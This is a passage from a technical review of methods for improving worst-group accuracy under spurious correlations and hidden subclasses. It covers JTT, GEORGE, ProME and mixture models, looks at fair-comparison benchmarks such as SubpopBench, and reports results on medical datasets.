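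CVaR training also emphasises high-loss cases, but it chooses them again at every step, whereas JTT chooses them once. Liu and colleagues found that JTT performed substantially better than CVaR training. On Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, JTT's worst-group accuracy was on average 16.2 points higher than ERM's, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO with true group labels. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than ERM's. JTT uses no group labels in training, but the researchers used them on a validation set to choose $\lambda$ and the stopping point. GEORGE used no group labels at all, so its results are not directly comparable.

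### When the errors point to the wrong cases

If the identification network classifies every training case correctly, the error set is empty and JTT becomes ordinary ERM. A large network can easily reach perfect training accuracy, as one trained with ordinary ERM did on Waterbirds in the group DRO experiments. JTT stops training the identification network early to prevent this.

JTT also depends on the identification network having learned a spurious feature. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how well errors then identify the neglected cases. Let $\rho$ be the share of cases in which the spurious feature matches the label, and $\epsilon$ the share in which the network's prediction departs from that feature. The share of errors that come from the neglected groups is

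$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=95\%$ and $\epsilon=2\%$, this is 72%, although the neglected groups make up only 5% of the data.

Without a spurious feature, a model's errors are much less useful for identifying a hidden subclass. On U-MNIST, the 8s make up about 0.6% of the training data, and an ERM network classifies about 94% of them correctly. At the accuracies Sohoni and colleagues measured, only 2% or 3% of the network's errors would be 8s. When Garg and colleagues ran JTT on this dataset, worst-subclass accuracy was 92.2%, slightly below the published ERM figure. On the biopsied ISIC lesions, JTT's AUC was 0.827, compared with 0.875 for ERM.

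Wrong labels are even more dangerous. Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong at random, and the identification network always predicts the bird type that matches the background. Its errors are then correctly labelled birds on the wrong background and mislabelled birds on the matching background. Each group makes up $0.95\times0.05=4.75\%$ of the data, so half of the error set is mislabelled. With $\lambda=20$, the five mislabelled birds in every 100 landbirds on land would have a total weight of 100, compared with 95 for the correctly labelled ones. A smaller $\lambda$ would limit the damage but would also help the neglected birds less.

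With enough wrong labels, clustering also has trouble telling a rare subclass from a collection of mistakes. Sohoni and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training cases and modified GEORGE to discard small clusters. The modified version still beat ERM by 3 points on the digits and by 0.04 in AUC on ISIC, as long as each superclass had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had members. They did not try the experiment on Waterbirds because its smallest subclass is only about 1% of the data.

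On text, neither idea has had much effect. Rao and colleagues tried both on hate speech, disaster tweets and business reviews. Compared with focal loss, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy by 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4 points, while JTT changed it by −2.3, −0.8 and +1.0. The groups in these test sets are so small that differences of this size could be due to chance. Group DRO, which used the recorded groups, didn't do much better, with changes of +0.6, +2.0 and −1.7.

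### Several prototypes for each class

GEORGE and JTT first identify which cases need more weight, then train the final network. Some newer methods instead use the classifier itself to divide the cases into groups.

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, keep the features of an ERM network and replace its final layer with a set of small classifiers. Classifier $j$ has one prototype $p_j^{(k)}$ for each class $k$, which is a point in the feature space, and favours the class whose prototype is closest:

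$$P_j(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(k)})}}{\sum_m e^{-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(m)})}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector and $D$ is a scaled distance. The method averages these probabilities over all the classifiers and picks the class with the highest average, so one confident classifier can outweigh two unsure ones. If one classifier gives an Arctic fox a 95% chance of being a fox and two others each give it 40%, the average is 58%.

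This helps only if the classifiers differ. The method trains them one after another, each on its own random sample of held-out data with the same number of cases from each class. It also adds a penalty proportional to $\lvert\langle p_i^{(k)},p_j^{(k)}\rangle\rvert$, which pushes each new prototype to point in a different direction from earlier prototypes of the same class. The method doesn't require any prototype to match a real subclass, but a varied set is more likely to include one that suits a neglected kind of case.

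To and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets without subgroup labels, and on six of them with labels too. They report that it often had higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods. As evidence that the prototypes capture subgroups, they show that the landbirds nearest to different prototypes share themes such as "on land" or "in water". But they chose these descriptions by looking at the images, and people can easily see a theme that has little to do with a classifier's mistakes.

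Because the features are frozen, the method can't recover information that the original network didn't keep. Rao and colleagues found that it did about as well as the alternatives when the language model was DeBERTa-v3. With ModernBERT, however, its worst-group accuracy on hate speech was 34.3%, compared with 54.8% for focal loss. They suggest that the frozen features were the reason.

### A tree of easy and hard cases

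In June 2026, Garg and colleagues released a method that groups cases by whether the network misclassified them, as JTT does, but keeps the groups in the finished classifier. The network starts with one output for each class. After a round of training, the method splits each class into an "easy" leaf for cases the network classified correctly and a "hard" leaf for the rest. The network then learns to predict the leaf as well as the class. The process can repeat, for up to three rounds in total. The method merges very small hard leaves back into their easy neighbours and stops splitting when accuracy on its own estimated groups falls too far.

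The highest-scoring leaf for a new image gives both the predicted class and an estimate of whether the case is easy or hard. After one split, the hard landbird leaf captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard blond leaf captured 73.3% of the blond men. The hard leaf for digits of five and above captured 71.4% of the 8s.

These figures measure recall, and the leaves' precision may be much lower. The easy blond leaf kept only 74.2% of the blond women. If the rest went to the hard leaf, and the proportions matched the training set, men would make up about 15% of the blond faces there, similar to their share in GEORGE's cluster. By the same calculation, as few as 6% of the high digits in the hard leaf would be 8s.

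The tree's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, far above GEORGE's published results. It used no group labels, even for tuning. ExMap, a 2024 method that clusters maps of the image regions a network relies on, also used no group labels and did better on Waterbirds (92.5%) but slightly worse on CelebA (84.4%). The tree's average accuracy on CelebA was 88.4%, about 7 points below ERM. It brought no gain on U-MNIST, where its accuracy on the worst subclass was 93.7%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that errors can't be used to isolate a subclass whose features are easy to learn.

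They also argue that separate classifiers for easy and hard cases can beat any single classifier on the worst group, by 14.6 percentage points in their example with Gaussian features. But to get the full advantage, the classifier for hard cases would have to use the spurious feature in reverse, and someone would have to know which cases are hard. If we knew that a bird's background was misleading, we could tell from seeing water that it was a landbird. The tree has to infer from the image whether the background is misleading, so it can gain less than the example suggests.

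### Mixtures and learned slices

A mixture model can learn the groups and the predictions together. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, ROME. ROME predicts numbers, such as grades or crime rates, rather than classes. It also needs sensitive attributes such as race or income, so it suits cases where these are recorded but nobody knows which combinations matter.

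In the neural version, a gating network uses the sensitive attributes to give person $i$ a weight $w_{ij}$ for each latent group $j$. A separate expert network $f_j$ for each group makes a prediction from the other attributes $A_i$, and the final prediction is the weighted average $\sum_j w_{ij}f_j(A_i)$. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{average}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{worst}}$$

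where $\mathcal L_{\text{worst}}$ is the largest loss of any latent group. The main experiments used $\alpha=0.05$, so average performance still dominates.

On three real datasets, ROME had a lower worst-group error than fairness methods that could not use sensitive attributes to make predictions. The gain was smaller against a plain network that could use them. Compared with that network, the better version of ROME reduced worst-group squared error by 0.7% on law-school data and 5% on crime data, but increased it by about 2% on census data.

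A linear version of ROME alternates between estimating each person's group and fitting a regression to each group. It cut worst-group error by 11% in simulations that matched its assumptions, but on the real data it sometimes failed to converge or gave all the groups nearly the same regression. GEORGE's theorem similarly assumes that the data are a mixture of a particular mathematical form.

Rao and colleagues' text method regroups the training examples after each round of training. It clusters them by content and by the classifier's predictions, then has a language model write more examples of the labels that are scarce in each cluster. On disaster tweets and business reviews, the clusters matched the recorded groups fairly well, scoring 0.64 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

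The researchers also tested whether the slices mattered by replacing them with random groups and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Worst-group accuracy fell from 57.7% to 55.2% on hate speech, from 71.8% to 70.8% on disaster tweets and from 80.9% to 80.0% on business reviews. These drops are small but consistent, whereas on CelebA GEORGE's original clusters did no better than random groups.

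## Do the training methods hold up under equal comparison?

Most of the gains in the last two sections come from papers that introduce a training method and compare it with ERM. In a fair comparison, every method has the same data, amount of tuning and group labels. The labels are easy to overlook because many methods that train without them still use them to choose a model.

### Choosing the model

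Developers train many candidate models with different settings and stopping times, then choose one by its score on a validation set. If that set has group labels, they can choose the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy, as the developers of JTT did. This practice is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used it to choose the final model for every method in its comparison, including methods designed to work without group labels.

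In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and ran each combination five times. They used the validation set to choose models in two ways, by worst-group accuracy and by overall accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set, averaged over the four datasets.

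| Training method | Group labels in training | Model chosen by worst-group accuracy | Model chosen by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Discarding cases until classes are equal | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Discarding cases until groups are equal | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
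| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Every method lost 10 to 24 points when the validation set had no group labels. A well-chosen ERM model (73.5%) beat a badly chosen group DRO model (65.6%), so the labels helped more in choosing a model than in training it.

A new method's apparent gain also depends on how well ERM was tuned. Liu and colleagues reported that JTT's worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points above ERM's on average. When Idrissi and colleagues gave both methods the same hyperparameter search, JTT led by 0.6 points. Their ERM networks reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 79.7% on that of CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% in the paper that introduced GEORGE. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) still uses a low baseline, 64.9% for ERM on Waterbirds. A new method that scored 80% there would beat that baseline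 by about 15 points but fall 5.5 points below Idrissi and colleagues' ERM.

### Substitutes for group labels

Without group labels, developers need some other score for ranking candidates. GEORGE uses accuracy on its worst cluster. The tree of easy and hard cases that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2026 uses accuracy on its worst estimated group, and allows for noise when deciding how many times to split. If the best such accuracy so far is $\hat a$, on a group of $n$ validation cases, a deeper tree must score at least

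$$\hat a-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

With $\hat a=80\%$ and $n=100$, the deeper tree may score up to 7.8 points lower. Such scores depend on the estimated groups. On CelebA, GEORGE's clusters made the failure look much smaller than it was.

A simpler substitute is *worst-class accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any single label. The main evidence for it comes from SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Change is Hard*, 2023). For six of the datasets, they calculated how much worst-group accuracy developers would lose by using each score, instead of the true worst-group accuracy, to decide when to stop training.

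| Score used to stop training | Average loss | Loss on CelebA | Loss on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is therefore a much better guide than overall accuracy, and it needs no group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses it where those labels are missing. But worst-class accuracy depends only on predictions and superclass labels, so it can't detect a silent failure. Suppose one network recognises 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men, and another recognises 88% and 80%. Men are 6% of the blond faces, so accuracy on the blond class is almost the same, at 87.0% for the first network and 87.5% for the second.

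Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy works on these benchmarks because networks that do poorly on the rare group usually do poorly on its whole class. It can still fail badly for a particular method. When Yang and colleagues chose JTT's settings this way, JTT scored 48.3% on CelebA, below ERM's 57.6%. JTT's published result, with group labels in the validation set, is 81.1%.

### ProME

The experiments with last-layer retraining showed that a network can have good features and a poor final layer. Developers who rank candidate networks before repairing that layer may therefore discard the one with the best features. In August 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues released *ProME*, a method that repairs the final layer of every candidate before ranking them.

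ProME begins with a classifier that has one prototype $\mu_k$ for each class, the average direction of that class's feature vectors. It gives training case $i$, with features $v_i$, a margin

$$s_i=\cos(v_i,\mu_{y_i})-\cos(v_i,\mu_{\text{other}})$$

A low margin means that the case looks little more like its own class than like the other one. The full method works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly, then split the training cases into two halves at the median margin.
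2. Continue training with a penalty on differences between the two halves, and save the network at intervals.
3. Freeze each saved network and fit a new final layer to validation cases, with equal weight on every group.
4. Keep the network and final layer that together have the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

The penalty in step 2 includes the variance of the two halves' losses. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.5, their average is 0.3 and their variance is 0.04. The larger loss equals the average plus the square root of the variance (0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5), so training that keeps the average and variance small also limits the larger loss.

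The halves are very imprecise groups, though. Birds on the wrong background make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so even if the ranking put all of them in the low-margin half, they would be only 10% of it. Wang and colleagues show a low-margin half in which 68% of the birds are on the wrong background, but it comes from test images, where such birds are far more common.

ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average of 87.0% is 3.1 points above that of the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Most of that lead comes from CivilComments, where ProME was 7.0 points ahead, compared with 0.2 points on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues copied the earlier methods' scores from the original papers, so differences in tuning may account for some of the lead.

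In their own control experiments on Waterbirds, they varied the first stage of training in four ways. The results suggest that the repair matters far more than the training before it.

| First stage | Worst-group accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin, as in ProME | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin, no penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split by margins from a separate network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

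After repair, the four versions differed by 1.3 points, about as much as training runs of the same version did. Repairing several candidates did help on CelebA, raising accuracy from 86.9% with one saved network to 89.3% with a choice of several. Randomly chosen candidates did slightly better, at 89.9%.

Steps 3 and 4 both need group labels, so ProME still needs a labelled validation set. On Waterbirds, with the same network, a final layer scored 92.5% when fitted to validation data and 73.8% when fitted to balanced training data. The difference was less than 2 points on CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. ProME also ranks each final layer on the same cases it used to fit that layer, which may favour a layer that suits those cases by chance.

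### Simple balancing and twelve datasets

The older independent comparisons have no new method to promote, apart from simple baselines. In the study by Idrissi and colleagues, sampling the classes equally took half as long as JTT and scored 2.1 points higher, though that lead is within the noise. Among the methods that trained without group labels, the only statistically significant difference on any dataset was that discarding cases until the classes were equal in size did poorly on CivilComments.

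With group labels, the only significant difference between methods was on MultiNLI, where group DRO scored 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Only 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that act as the spurious feature. Discarding cases until the groups are equal is drastic for such a limited problem, since it leaves about 4% of the data.

On the other three datasets, discarding cases worked about as well as group DRO, and each pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39. Discarding also needed little regularisation. Restricting the comparison to weakly regularised models lowered average worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points for discarding and 10.3 for group DRO. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks may be too easy, or that the other methods waste most of the data.

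For SubpopBench, a broader comparison, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. They tried 16 random settings for each method and reran the best setting three times. Their hardest test provided no group labels for training or validation, so methods that need groups used the classes instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy in that test. CXRMultisite contains chest X-rays from more than one hospital.

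| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CXRMultisite | Average of the other eight | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 59.2% | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Last layer retrained with balanced sampling (CRT) | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 66.1% |
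| Last layer retrained by deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 66.2% |

Deep feature reweighting had the highest average, 6.3 points above ERM, but all of that gain came from four datasets. On the other eight, it averaged half a point below ERM.

Yang and colleagues trace this pattern to the kind of problem in each dataset. Retraining the final layer on balanced data helped where the main problem was a spurious feature or a rare class. It brought no gain where the main problem was *attribute imbalance*, meaning that some kinds of case are rarer than others within a class, and it did slightly worse than ERM where some kinds of case were missing from training. A hidden subclass that is merely rare, like the 8s in U-MNIST, is a case of attribute imbalance, so these results suggest that retraining the final layer does little for the simplest kind of hidden subclass.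 Balancing the data while the network learned its features helped slightly with attribute imbalance.

### Who gains and who loses

The training methods usually raise accuracy a lot on the worst group and lower it a little on each of the others. On CelebA, group DRO with true labels raised accuracy on the worst group, blond men, by 49 points and lowered overall accuracy from 95.7% to 92.8%. In 10,000 images with the same mix as the training set, about 85 would show blond men. Group DRO would classify about 42 more of these correctly, but about 330 fewer of the other images. Deep feature reweighting and JTT lowered overall accuracy on CelebA further, to 91.1% and 88.0%, in the comparison by Garg and colleagues.

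Some of the gain in worst-group accuracy may come from a different threshold rather than a better classifier. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The table compares the threshold that maximises overall accuracy with the one halfway between the centres, which is best when both classes count equally.

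| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy | 46% | 98% | 93% | 74% |
| Classes count equally | 84% | 84% | 84% | 37% |

Accuracy on the worse class rises by 38 points, although the scores and the AUC of 0.92 haven't changed. A hospital could get the same result by moving the threshold of its ordinary classifier. A threshold shift probably explains much of the jump on CheXpert, where every method in the table above that balances the classes scored about 75%. This explanation also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) on their worst class. On Waterbirds, a new threshold can't be the whole explanation, because ERM often misclassifies both kinds of bird on the wrong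 background, and moving the threshold to reduce errors on one kind increases them on the other.

### Patient records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods help patients. They predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions from three databases of health records, the largest with 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by recorded age, sex, and race or ethnicity. They compared ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, equal sampling of groups, choosing models by their worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO. They judged the models by AUC, average loss and calibration, none of which depends on a threshold.

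No approach consistently did better than ERM. There were small exceptions, such as equal sampling, which improved calibration for Black patients when predicting death. Group DRO by age lowered AUC and worsened calibration, especially for younger patients.

A likely reason is that the group with the highest loss is not always the one on which the model performs worst. Death rates were 4.1% among patients aged 75 to 89 and 0.7% among those under 30. A model that simply predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have an average loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Group DRO would therefore concentrate on the older patients, even though ERM's AUC was 0.73 for both groups. The version of group DRO that corrects for such differences reduced performance the least.

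Pfohl and colleagues used large datasets and powerful models, and they caution that the methods might help more with small samples or extreme imbalance. Some of their groups were too small for precise estimates, and grouping patients by one attribute at a time can miss hidden stratification. They recommend collecting more data on poorly served groups, or more informative data. In SubpopBench, image networks pretrained on larger and more varied datasets did consistently better on the worst group.

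### What has changed since

Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 come from the developers of new methods and reuse published scores, so they don't establish which method is best. Some of the results are encouraging, though. XRM infers groups, without any group labels, from the mistakes of two networks trained on different halves of the data. Wang and colleagues list its average worst-group accuracy with group DRO as 83.1% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.4% for group DRO with true group labels. On U-MNIST, Garg and colleagues found that deep feature reweighting with a labelled validation set raised accuracy on the worst digit from 93.9% to 97.1%, while ExMap reached 96.7% without group labels. Accuracy on a merely rare subclass can therefore improve, at least in a simple task.

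There was no such progress on ISIC, the skin-lesion collection. Among the eight other methods in the comparison by Garg and colleagues, the best improved on ERM's AUC by only 0.002 for lesions without a coloured patch and 0.005 for those that had needed a biopsy, which is no more than the variation between training runs. CAPRA's mixed results on medical images don't change this conclusion.

### How far the benchmarks carry over

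Waterbirds and CelebA each have four known groups and one dominant spurious feature. A disease may have dozens of subclasses, some subtle and some often mislabelled, and the failures may not be explained by any single feature. Even the chest X-ray datasets in SubpopBench define their groups by recorded attributes rather than by kinds of disease.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another. It concludes that some benchmarks don't measure performance meaningfully and that several methods are not robust enough for widespread use. Similarly, in the SubpopBench results, deep feature reweighting beat ERM by 20 points on Waterbirds but was slightly worse on six of the other eleven datasets.

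Santurkar and colleagues argue that an artificial benchmark like BREEDS is useful because researchers can say exactly what has changed between training and testing, which real medical data seldom allow. Also, a method that fails even on Waterbirds, another artificial benchmark, is unlikely to cope with a harder version of the same problem.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. A hospital that already knows its classifier relies on chest drains can sensibly use results on Waterbirds, which also has a single strong spurious feature. But a hospital that hasn't yet found the failing subclass can't tell which benchmark its problem resembles.
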